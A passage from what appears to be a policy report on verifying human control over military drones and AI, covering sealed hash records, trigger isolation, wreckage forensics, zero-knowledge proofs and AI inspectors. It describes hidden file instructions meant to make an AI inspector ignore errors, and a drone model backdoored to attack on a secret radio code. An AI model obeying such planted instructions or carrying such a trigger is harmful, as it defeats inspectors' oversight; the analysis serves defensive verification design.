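A state that gives someone else a file's hash has therefore committed itself to one version of the file without revealing it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use such commitments to declare where their conventional forces were.

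The hash has to go to an outside party. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, points out that Amazon's cloud service protects its logs with hashes but requires users to trust Amazon, so the hashes do not help in a dispute with Amazon. Gubrud and Altmann would give the hashes to an international treaty organisation with its own inspectors. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the console made it, and the record's original accuracy depends on the equipment.

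AI might eventually weaken the mathematics behind hash functions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes AI-designed attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, expects the family of methods that includes AES to survive. Hash functions use similar mathematics. He may be right, but AI is improving at mathematics too quickly for a treaty to depend on his prediction. States could lodge two hashes of every record, made with unrelated functions, so that a flaw in one function would not ruin the archive.

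### One attack, from the order to the inquiry

Suppose a drone destroys an enemy artillery gun on 3 March, and the enemy later claims that no person ordered the attack. The drone and its control console each have a "glass box", a small recorder whose hardware and software anyone can study.

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | The owner registers the drone and console, and inspectors check the glass boxes | How many armed drones and consoles the owner has |
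| 14:03:05 | The operator selects the gun on the screen | Nothing |
| 14:03:12 | The operator orders the attack, and the console's glass box stores the time and a hash of the record | Nothing |
| 14:03:14 | The drone fires, and its glass box stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data | Only what witnesses see |
| 14:03:15 | The console sends its hash and time to the drone's glass box | Nothing |
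| Two weeks later | Inspectors download the contents of both glass boxes | How many attacks there were, when, and which console was in contact with which drone |
| Eight months later | The owner hands over the record of this attack | What the operator saw, who gave the order and how long it took |

The inspectors hash the record they receive and compare it with the hash from March. If the hashes match, the record has not changed. The inspectors then check that the console's time is earlier than the drone's, as it must be if the order caused the shot. The console's hash in the drone's glass box confirms that the console and drone were in contact. If the owner refuses to produce the record, the inspectors cannot say what happened, but the owner has failed to show that it complied.

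Altmann suggests waiting months, but not much more than a year, before requesting the record of an attack, so that its release would no longer affect the fighting. Inspectors could choose attacks at random or respond to complaints. A complaint might cite a reaction that seemed too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than operators could plausibly control.

Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the archive of hashes would find only "strings of gibberish", but the times stored with the hashes would show how often each console was used to attack and perhaps how many crews worked at night. The owner could instead put the time inside the sealed record and deposit its hashes every hour. This would still prove roughly when it made them, though the number of attacks would remain visible.

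An owner may want to open only part of a record, but a single hash can confirm only the whole file. *DroneXNFT* (2024), a civilian proposal for protecting drone flight data, uses a Merkle tree, which would solve this problem. Suppose the record consists of the operator's video ($d_1$), the drone's pictures ($d_2$), the commands ($d_3$) and the identities ($d_4$). The owner hashes each part, combines the results in pairs, and lodges only the final hash:

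$$H_{\text{root}} = H\big(H(H(d_1),H(d_2)),\;H(H(d_3),H(d_4))\big)$$

To reveal only the commands, the owner gives the inspectors $d_3$, $H(d_4)$ and $H(H(d_1),H(d_2))$. The inspectors can calculate $H_{\text{root}}$ from these without seeing either video. The owner should add random characters to short items such as an officer's number, because an inspector could otherwise hash every possible number until one matched.

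### Orders without judgement

The commands alone would show that an order came from the console, but not that the operator had thought about it. In the example, seven seconds passed between selecting the gun and ordering the attack. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University describes a case in which neither an algorithm nor the people deferring to it recognised that a building had been a working school for more than a decade. A sealed record of such an attack would still contain a valid human order.

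Gubrud and Altmann propose a strict standard under which commanders must hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, target recognition or processing of the raw data. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. Inspectors could use the video to check whether the screen showed enough for a person to decide, but not whether the operator paid attention.

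Checking more records would help show patterns in how operators make decisions. An operator who approved 300 recommendations out of 300, each within two seconds, was probably not judging them. Larger samples also make violations easier to find. If 1% of a state's attacks broke the rule, 50 random checks would have about a 40% chance of including at least one violation, and 300 checks would have about a 95% chance. But a rival would also learn a great deal about the state's tactics from 300 opened records.

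The standard may be too strict for the states that would have to accept it, because many of their weapons already use software to pick out possible targets. A looser rule would have to define how far an operator may rely on that software, but states have not yet agreed in the United Nations talks on what human control requires.

Records of past attacks also cannot show whether a state is keeping an autonomous mode in reserve for a major war. Gubrud and Altmann reply that effective autonomous weapons need extensive development and trials, which are hard to hide. They consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at military targets without strategic importance, but expect states to need stronger measures for weapons aimed at more important targets.

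The glass boxes could also be used for spying, because a rival's inspectors would be checking electronics inside control rooms. Gubrud and Altmann rely on the boxes' open design, but a published design doesn't prove that a particular box follows it. The two sides could build the boxes together and each take apart a random sample. To reduce the number of visits, Altmann also suggests that the owner collect the hashes on a national server and send them over a secure link.

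### Opening only the trigger

Mittelsteadt wants inspectors to confirm, before any attack, that only a person can order one. He divides a drone's subsystems into two groups. "Quarantine zones" stay closed to inspectors, who assume that they contain AI. "Verification zones" are open to inspection and include the system that releases the weapons. Inspectors trace every path by which a command could reach the release system. If any path starts in a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection.

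A closed part of the drone might hide a program to fire the weapons. An inspector can address this concern by checking whether such a program could reach the trigger, without needing to know whether it exists. Fuel management, for example, could stay closed if it had no connection to the weapons.

An operator's order has to travel through the drone's radio and perhaps its main computer, which the owner will want to keep closed to inspectors. Mittelsteadt therefore puts a "verification checkpoint" in front of the release system to accept commands only from approved sources. The operator's console could give each order a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The closed subsystems could then relay orders but not create them. The checkpoint's software might be short enough for an inspector to read in full.

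A program on the ground could sign orders as easily as a person could, so the inspector would have to trace the orders back to the operator's controls. The physical keys that Gubrud and Altmann propose would help with this.

Mittelsteadt would also leave the drone's operating system closed, because states usually treat its design as highly secret. But an operating system controls the programs that run on it, so a checkpoint running on a closed one would be no more trustworthy than the system itself. Inspectors would need the checkpoint to run on a separate chip between the main computer and the weapons. Another of his options is an "air gap", meaning that the AI has no connection to the weapon release. This is easier to verify but would prevent the AI from passing on even a target's position.

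A successful inspection would show that only an approved console could order the drone to fire on the day of the inspection, but not who chose the target. Mittelsteadt describes a "centaur checkpoint" that lets an AI send coordinates to the weapon but stops it from ordering the weapon to fire, so the AI might choose every target while a person gave the order.

Inspectors would also see how the drone authenticates its orders and perhaps which weapons it can carry. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep their most secret technology out of any zone they know rivals will see, but he accepts that openness increases the risk of cyberattack. A flaw in the checkpoint would be especially serious, because a rival who found it might be able to block or forge the drone's orders.

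Existing drones are often too interconnected for this method, and Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce it gradually as they design new ones. Some American designs have become better suited to it. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes an Air Force standard that separates the software for flying missions from the aircraft. In April 2026 a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy programs during a three-hour flight. If inspectors had to approve all the software, they could not keep up with such changes. Under Mittelsteadt's scheme, the changes wouldn't matter as long as no program could get past the checkpoint.

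However, the Air Force adopted the standard to avoid depending on one supplier, not to isolate the trigger. In a February flight, the software interpreted and carried out an operator's high-level commands, and the operator could still intervene. An agreement would have to specify whether such a command counts as ordering an attack.

Countries that import drones may be unable to open them to inspection, because the supplier controls the code. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) cites a count of 167 drone systems with autonomous features that the African Union and 19 African countries acquired between 2000 and 2024. Buyers often cannot check suppliers' claims about these features. The Future Society recommends contracts that require verification at delivery and after every update. The buyer could also show the results to neighbouring countries.

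### Chips, altered code and radio emissions

Mittelsteadt suggests several ways to support these inspections, none of which he considers sufficient. Besides looking for AI chips, inspectors could check that no wire connects the weapon-release system to an AI elsewhere. Looking at a chip reveals less than reading code does, although Mittelsteadt warns that he may have missed some of the risks. He also acknowledges that inspectors would need an agreed way to recognise the many kinds of AI chip. Recognising them has become harder since he wrote in 2021, because many ordinary processors now include circuits for AI.

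Inspectors could detect later changes by comparing hashes of the code from one visit to the next. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that periodically hashes the drone's code and broadcasts the result. The drone's owner would need to be sure that the broadcasts did not reveal its position, and the inspectors would need to be sure that the device was hashing the code actually in use. He thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone will break a leading hash function, but still wants governments to have a plan in case it happens.

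Another technique is obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot read it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with the drone's software later. Mittelsteadt is doubtful, because the best methods available to him took only about a day to crack. A rival with a scrambled copy could also run it to learn what it does and look for weaknesses.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adapting secure devices for AI chips to provide assurances about how a drone makes decisions. If the devices only verified compliance with a rule, without enforcing it, the drone's owner could switch off verification and break its promise at any time. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind to a violation.

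Mittelsteadt's most unusual idea is to monitor the faint electromagnetic waves, known as Van Eck radiation, that electronic devices give off as they run code. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal patterns after an inspection and report any unfamiliar one, without needing to read the code. In research funded by the American defence agency DARPA, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time.

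Sensors need a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If they checked 500 drones once a day and gave a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, they would produce about 180 false alarms a year. Mittelsteadt lists several possible causes, including ageing circuits, power lines, radar jammers and the varied data that AI models process. Armed drones are likely to encounter jammers in the situations where a false accusation would do the most harm. He argues that an imperfect sensor is still useful if an alarm leads only to another inspection.

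The sensor is also the part of Mittelsteadt's plan that could most easily be used for espionage, because intelligence services intercept the same radiation to learn what computers are doing. He thinks the signals from a drone are too garbled to reveal its algorithms but clear enough to reveal a change. That balance could shift as AI gets better at interpreting noisy signals. An information barrier that reported only "match" or "no match" would reduce the danger, provided the owner could confirm that the sensor stored nothing else.

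### Evidence from wreckage

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes a way to check human control that would not need the drone owner's help. Armies lose drones in large numbers, and investigators can recover them. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already identify drone components and trace where they came from. Investigators would combine this evidence with observations of the attack. The last column of the table draws partly on Mittelsteadt's doubts about chips.

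| Evidence | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No equipment to receive remote commands | The drone attacked by itself | A person may have programmed a fixed destination |
| An AI chip | The drone could recognise targets | The chip may only have guided it to a target that a person chose |
| No AI chip | A person controlled the attack | A small drone can run AI on an ordinary processor |
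| Flight logs, pictures and video | How the drone behaved before the attack | The data may be encrypted or missing |
| A reaction too fast for a person | Software decided to attack | A person may have authorised the attack in advance |
| Hundreds of drones attacking together | No operator controlled each one | People may have programmed their routes |

Clues are more convincing in combination. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that an attack was autonomous, then find two independent clues, each four times as likely to appear after an autonomous attack as after a human-controlled one. The chance rises to 80%. However, clues from the same drone are rarely independent. Whether 80% is enough to justify sanctions is a political decision.

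A disputed attack in Libya shows how difficult the last step can be. A United Nations report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Finding the relevant software in a wrecked drone would have confirmed that capability, but not how the drone was used. A sealed record of the attack might have settled the dispute.

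Kallenborn acknowledges that forensic work has limits. Investigators know the components and software of many commercial drones, but military drones are less familiar, and some encrypt their data or destroy themselves. He suggests also using intercepted orders and evidence from a state's doctrine and training. Even with this evidence, he expects the threat of exposure to deter only particularly flagrant uses and to strengthen norms against the rest.

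Examining wrecked drones reveals almost nothing more about the owner's technology, because its drones fall into enemy hands with or without an agreement. The accuser risks more, because publishing its evidence could show what its laboratories can recover from a wreck, and the owner could then change its next design. The side that recovers a wreck is usually the owner's enemy, so other governments would have more reason to trust a neutral laboratory.

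### What drone warfare changes

None of the three designs is ready for use. Gubrud and Altmann described their scheme in 2013 as a conceptual sketch. In 2024 Altmann was still asking engineers to develop the glass boxes and test them in simulations, and he also wanted a systematic study of possible cheating. Mittelsteadt's emission sensor is theoretical apart from the experiments on malicious software. Drone forensics is established, but Kallenborn wants new research on whether investigators can tell an autonomous attack from a remote-controlled one.

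By early 2025 Ukraine and Russia had both built and fielded more than a million drones. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as causing casualties in Ukraine every day. The term can include drones that steer themselves towards a target an operator has chosen, which an agreement would have to treat differently from drones that choose their own targets.

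Altmann expects secure records to cost a negligible amount compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for a large aircraft that flies for years, but less plausible for a million small drones that would all need to be registered and inspected, though many last for only one flight. For weapons that destroy themselves in an attack, he proposes that the drone send its data to the control station beforehand and that the station store both hashes. Inspectors could then concentrate on the consoles, but they would lose the independent record on the drone.

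That solution also depends on a working radio link. If jamming cuts the link after an operator has chosen a target, the drone may be unable to send its data, and an attack that a person properly ordered could look like a violation. Military commanders want autonomy partly because links fail, so such cases would be common. A treaty would need a rule for them, such as accepting the console's record alone if it shows which target the operator chose and when contact was lost.

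| Type of drone | Sealed records | Verification zones | Forensic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reusable aircraft | Practical, since there are fewer of them and they return to base | Practical for new modular designs | Few wrecks to study |
| Small one-way drone | Mainly at the console, and only while the link works | Possible for samples from a factory, but designs change often | Many wrecks, often badly damaged |
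| Swarm | One order may cover many attacks | The trigger can be checked, but not how the swarm divides its targets | Behaviour is visible, but hard to interpret |

War also weakens two arguments for sealed records. Gubrud and Altmann expected large trials to expose a secret autonomous weapon, but an army at war can hide tests of new software among thousands of ordinary combat drone flights. Altmann argued in 2024 that a ban was still possible because armed forces did not yet depend on autonomous weapons, and warned that this opportunity might disappear within a few years. An army that now relies on autonomy to get past jamming would give up much more under a ban.

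Heavy drone losses, however, make inspection less dangerous in one respect. If a rival has already recovered many drones of one type, and encryption has not protected their software, the owner reveals little by showing that software to inspectors. This does not apply to advanced aircraft that have never been lost over enemy territory, and states will guard those more closely.

States could try sealed records before they agree on any ban. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the records' hashes as a confidence-building measure. A government accused of an autonomous attack could then choose to release its record of the attack, and the intermediary could confirm that it was the one sealed at the time.

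## Proving a fact about a system without revealing the system

A sealed record protects an owner's secrets only until someone disputes an attack, because inspectors then have to read the record. Nuclear physicists have worked on the harder problem of confirming a fact about a secret object without ever showing it. Cryptographers have solved a mathematical version of that problem, and researchers are now applying the solution to AI.

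### Warheads behind an information barrier

American and Soviet treaties limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because nobody had a safe way to inspect a warhead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) explains that measuring a warhead could reveal how much explosive power its design gets from its mass, or how its makers made it so small. A rival could use this information to improve its own weapons.

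American national laboratories developed a method that compares each warhead with a "golden copy". Inspectors take the golden copy from a deployed weapon they choose at random, so they have good reason to think it is real. A detector measures both behind an information barrier, which keeps the measurements secret and shows the inspectors only whether the two match.

Both sides then have to trust the barrier. The host needs to know that the barrier does not store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors need to know that it will not report a match for everything. Neither side can easily check a modern chip, which may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show. Some researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, which have larger parts.

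Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier without any digital parts. It consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. The device sends pulses of neutrons through an object and times their arrival. Neutrons with more energy arrive sooner, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows and shows the count on a row of lights. Only 15 components carry the raw signal, so the host knows where to look for a leak.

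In a laboratory test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium plates, which stood in for a golden copy, from depleted uranium plates, which stood in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues did not work out how the two sides would certify the components. Someone could still swap a component during manufacture or shipping, or tamper with the detector and cables.

The counts could reveal something about a warhead, so the host also puts a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam. Suppose 240 of 1,000 neutrons reach the detector. The foil might have let through 80% and the warhead 30%, or the foil 40% and the warhead 60%. The inspectors cannot tell which, but they use the same foil for the golden copy, so the counts still match if the warheads do. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes a related design from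 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which the detector has a single pixel and so does not form an image.

### Counts that add up to the same total

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret measurements. Their design is a physical form of zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement true while revealing nothing else. Neutrons pass through the warhead into a set of detectors that count them. The host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. The numbers below are invented.

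| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 500 | 600 |
| Neutrons through a genuine warhead | 300 | 500 | 400 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 300 | 620 | 400 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,000** | **1,120** | **1,000** |

The inspectors read only the totals. They knew beforehand that a genuine warhead would give about 1,000 at every detector, so they learn nothing about its shape from those readings. The fake lets too many neutrons through to detector B, raising its total by 120. A count of 1,000 normally varies by about 32, so an excess that large is unlikely to be chance.

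That variation could reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 700 and 500 every time, repeated totals would vary by about 17 at detector A and 22 at detector B, and the inspectors could work out the original counts of 300 and 500. The host therefore lets the preloads vary at random in the same way as neutron counts, so every total varies by about 32.

A dishonest host might preload detector B with 380 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use for the golden copy and which for the warhead under test. If both sets suit the fake, the golden copy fails the test. If only one does, the host escapes detection half the time. Over ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping every time is less than one in a thousand.

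No future computer could extract the 300 from the total, because the total doesn't depend on it. An honest host can still reveal information by mistake. If it places a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the totals will differ from 1,000 in a pattern that reflects the warhead's shape.

### Proofs about a model's computation

A hash identifies an AI model but does not show what it does. In the mathematical version of a zero-knowledge proof, the owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, much like a hash, then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the stated result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to language models' scores on public tests. The owner can prove that the model reached a given score without revealing the weights, and cannot substitute other weights or claim a score the model did not achieve.

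Proving every step of a large model's computation is slow, so *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks a random sample instead. It is for customers who want to know whether an AI company is running the model they paid for. The company commits to all the intermediate results, and a hash of this commitment determines which steps the proof has to cover, so the company cannot choose the easy ones.

If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random checks will all miss it with probability

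$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

Song's standard setting uses 105 checks in each of three groups and is meant to catch a company that gets at least half the work wrong. The probability that all 105 checks would miss this is $2^{-105}$. If the company kept making new commitments in the hope that one would pass, its chance of success after $2^{64}$ attempts would be about one in two trillion.

Producing a proof still takes a lot of computation, but checking a finished one is quick. An ordinary processor checked proofs of about 8 megabytes in roughly a hundredth of a second.

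| System | Model | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, an earlier system that proves every step | Language models | Proving took 71 to 93 times as long as the model's initial processing of the prompt |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | A sampled proof in 450 seconds on a graphics chip |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | A development run with only a few checks |
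| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | One part of the proof in 1.5 seconds, with the weights it used made public |

Song had not yet proved that the faster version used for the last three rows reveals nothing. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, while keeping the size of the proof constant. Model size is less of a problem for drones than for command software. ResNet18, an image-recognition model, has only about 12 million weights, so it would probably be practical for an army to prove every step of a similar model's work.

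Sampling is better at catching commercial cheating than military cheating. A company that secretly uses a cheaper model gets most of the computation wrong, but an army might want to change only one decision. If 1% of the steps were wrong, all 105 checks in a group would miss them about 35% of the time, and the army could try again. Song acknowledges that the system may not catch small changes to a model's output. Lowering the threshold from half the computation to a tenth would require 2,073 checks and cost about 6.6 times as much.

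*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation needed by checking only selected paths through a model. The method relies on different models leaving statistically different traces, and a cheat might train another AI system to imitate the expected traces. It also reveals some of the model's internal values unless the owner adds a zero-knowledge proof for each path.

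Even full proofs can leak information when an attempt to produce one fails. Most systems prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, but the real model rounds its calculations differently. An honest owner sometimes cannot produce a proof because the two versions disagree, and whether they disagree depends on the secret values. Song shows that an observer who sees enough failures can learn something about those values. FlashProve-Next avoids this by checking the real calculation and allowing for small rounding errors.

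States may also want proof of how a model was trained. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose one proof at the start of training, others during the run, and attestations that the run has kept to agreed rules throughout. They estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months and slow training by less than 10%. They also list 13 problems that researchers still have to solve.

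### What the mathematics takes for granted

Song's proofs depend on hash functions being hard to break. The AI-designed attacks Anthropic described did not target hash functions. General advances in solving hard mathematical problems would weaken the proofs only if they made it practical to break a hash function of the size in use. Some systems with very short proofs rely instead on problems in number theory that a large quantum computer could solve.

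A state should worry about secrecy as well as forgery. If someone breaks the mathematics behind a type of proof in ten years, inspectors can stop accepting such proofs, but a rival may have stored old ones and could try to extract secrets from them. Military users should therefore prefer proofs that hide information no matter how much computing power a rival has, as the preloaded detectors do.

Ordinary programming mistakes may be a more immediate danger. In some zero-knowledge systems, programmers have mistranslated a computation into equations, which made it possible to prove false statements. Song reduces this risk by having a computer check much of the mathematical argument in the proof language Lean.

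Some facts are also hard to put into equations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that need an outside judgement or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. Earlier theoretical work had found limits on how quickly anyone can verify computations that depend on such outside answers, even when nothing is secret. Deciding whether a picture shows a soldier or a farmer also requires an outside judgement, so a zero-knowledge proof can show that a model labelled the person a soldier but not that the label was right.

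### Running a secret test on a secret model

A trusted execution environment is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but its users have to trust the hardware. It is a protected part of a chip that runs code privately and can attest to which code ran. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash, so outsiders can check whether it matches the hash of the program they agreed on. The computer's owner cannot see the data the program is processing.

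Suppose the United States and China agree that targeting software must never select a marked ambulance. The United States encrypts its model, China encrypts a set of test pictures, and both send their files to the protected environment. The agreed program runs the model on the pictures and releases only "pass" or "fail". China does not get the model, and the United States cannot train the model on the test pictures.

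Civilian methods for proving a fact about a system without revealing it already work. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks companies could use the approach at scale today. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's and Amazon's main AI services did not offer customers this kind of protected processing, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not document it. Providers could adapt existing equipment within two or three years if a regulator required it.

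State secrets would need stronger protection. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a meeting on AI verification, notes that users have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and how they manage its keys. The protection is also limited against an attacker with physical access to the chip. Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions if the United States or China tried hard to break them. China would have another reason for doubt, since the chips Harack names as supporting this technology come from the American company Nvidia.

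*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a secure chip's attestation shows which code ran, not that the code enforced the right rules about disclosure. If the agreed program accidentally included some of the model's weights in its answer, the chip would still attest that the agreed program had run. The timing and power use of computing jobs can also reveal what an organisation is working on, even when all its data is secure.

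For the most sensitive secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A model's owner would run the model on its own computers, which would produce cryptographic commitments to the work. The owner would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where the commitments would show that the data was unchanged and agreed programs would test it. Neither side would have to rely on a protected chip in the other's building, but both would need to trust the centre's computers.

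### An AI model as the inspector

A fixed program can count a model's errors, but it cannot judge whether software matches its design document. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses a language model in a trusted execution environment to make this judgment. The inspecting side asks the language model questions about the owner's files. For each question, the language model can make up to 50 file requests or searches, and a filter allows only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. The owner receives an encrypted report of the language model's reasoning, which the inspecting side cannot read.

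An answer chosen from four options conveys at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits. This is far too little to copy a model's weights, but enough to reveal a short secret. An inspector could locate a hidden base to within a kilometre, in an area of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres, with only 20 yes-or-no questions. The owner therefore needs a say in the questions as well as a limit on their number. The similar design in *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* requires both sides to sign a plan that specifies the data, the instructions to the model and the form of the answer.

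Allowing the model to write freely would be much riskier. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret and asked them to write about something else. A test to identify which of two candidate secrets matched the text was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the models to hide the secret reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. For example, a model told to hide the word "patience" hinted at it through contrast, by writing about a furious trader smashing furniture.

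Long exchanges are dangerous even if every statement in them is accurate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that a transcript can gradually disclose a hidden idea while the AI system still performs its task well. Stopping the exchange can also reveal information, so even an answer of "error" may do harm.

Daley wants designers to measure such leakage over repeated questions and in combination with other data. His goal, which he calls "filterability," is that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state can check what they collected and kept. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that success in these tasks does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

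Rowstron tested the sealed inspector on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The inspector checked five claims about each program and could distinguish the right code from unrelated code used as a control. But the models that could run inside the protected environment were less capable, so the prototype sent material to an outside company's model, which an army could not do with classified files.

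The owner might also hide instructions in its files, such as a comment telling the inspector to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such instructions out, since the inspector has to read the files. The system keeps a signed record of what the inspector read, but the record helps only if someone later finds the hidden instructions. If the inspector is a publicly available model, the owner can test instructions on a copy until they work. The auditor-in-a-box design would make this harder by choosing at random among several models at the last moment and letting each side screen the files with its own secret filter.

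The design also lets a wrongly accused owner appeal by correcting a misleading item or proposing another question that would clear it. The sealed model then evaluates the new evidence. The proposal's prediction that this will resolve nearly every dispute is too optimistic, because a state may be unable to explain an innocent program without revealing another secret. The prototype is far from ready for military use. It runs on real protected hardware, but its demonstration lets anyone log in as either party and see the data.

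### Human inspectors

Human inspectors can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. But the system's owner has to trust their discretion and loyalty, and American intelligence officers' use of inspection teams in Iraq shows that working for an international body guarantees neither.

Rival countries have usually sent their own inspectors to verify treaties. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, found that 95% of the two-country verification arrangements in the treaties it examined worked this way. Agreements among many countries used an international institution about half the time. Institutions also take on more of the contentious work. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that they ran only 21% of all arrangements but 9 of the 13 for challenging a suspected violation. A neutral institution's findings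 are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

AI inspectors would be expensive to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors may also have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can test for a banned substance.

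Human inspectors have decades of experience with missiles and chemical plants, but not with a rival's military AI. The nearest precedent is a civilian one, in which the evaluation group METR placed one of its testers inside Anthropic. The auditor-in-a-box proposal would build on such visits. People would choose the questions, connect the sealed inspector to the company's systems, and return periodically to check that it is still connected. Between visits, it might release a single yes or no each week. Rivals might prefer this to permanent human inspectors, though each visit would still expose whatever the visitors saw.

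### When the proof is sound but the test is wrong

Even if all these methods work perfectly, they could miss dangerous behavior. Suppose an owner proves that its drone model never attacked without an order in 1,000 test scenes. If the scenes fairly represent the conditions in which the army will use the drone, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But the owner could have trained the model to attack freely after receiving a secret radio code, and a test without the code would not reveal this.

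Better tests would help only partly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that evaluators can retrain a model or try other ways to draw out its abilities, but cannot currently establish an upper limit on what it can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that even a reliable test does not show whether the rule it checks serves the agreement's purpose. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task in this respect because, as Fujimoto and Benz observe, they could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check against objective standards.

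States can avoid much of this problem by proving a narrower fact. The program in Mittelsteadt's checkpoint could be simple enough for engineers to prove that it rejects every unsigned firing order, rather than testing it on a sample of orders. If the weapon-release system has no other input, the proof covers the fact the inspectors care about.

The owner could also prove something about one model and use another. Song's method shows that a company has a valid record of the committed model's work, but not which machine did the work. This does customers little harm, because producing the record later costs the company at least as much as running the right model from the start. An army might accept that expense. It could use a forbidden model in combat, run the permitted one on the same pictures afterwards, and submit a genuine proof whenever the two models gave the same answer.

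To catch cases where the models disagreed, inspectors would need a record of what the drone did. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce a modern AI system's output exactly if they know all the relevant settings. A drone could seal its pictures, settings and decisions with a hash during the flight. Inspectors could later pick some decisions and rerun the approved model on the same pictures in a neutral facility, so that they never took the weights away. Any difference would mean a failed check. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* favours rerunning computations now and using zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. It warns that the two sides need to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch, because an innocent fault could look like cheating.

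Commercial demand may make these tools available before any treaty requires them. According to the AViD summary, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype. Companies want this kind of proof partly to detect tampering by their own staff.

It remains much harder to prove that nothing else is running. A sealed record shows what the approved model did, but a second model on a spare processor would leave no trace in it. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for all the computing hardware on the drone.

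## Monitoring the data centres behind military AI

Accounting for every processor is more realistic in a data centre than on a drone. A large data centre houses many expensive chips in one building, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why so many proposals for AI agreements focus on compute. Outsiders can detect it, governments can withhold it through export controls, and inspectors can measure it by counting arithmetic operations. Algorithms and data are harder to track because a copy takes up almost no space, while electricity is easy to meter but has too many other uses.

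The chips also come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies make the specialised memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Governments could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

### An agreement to give warning

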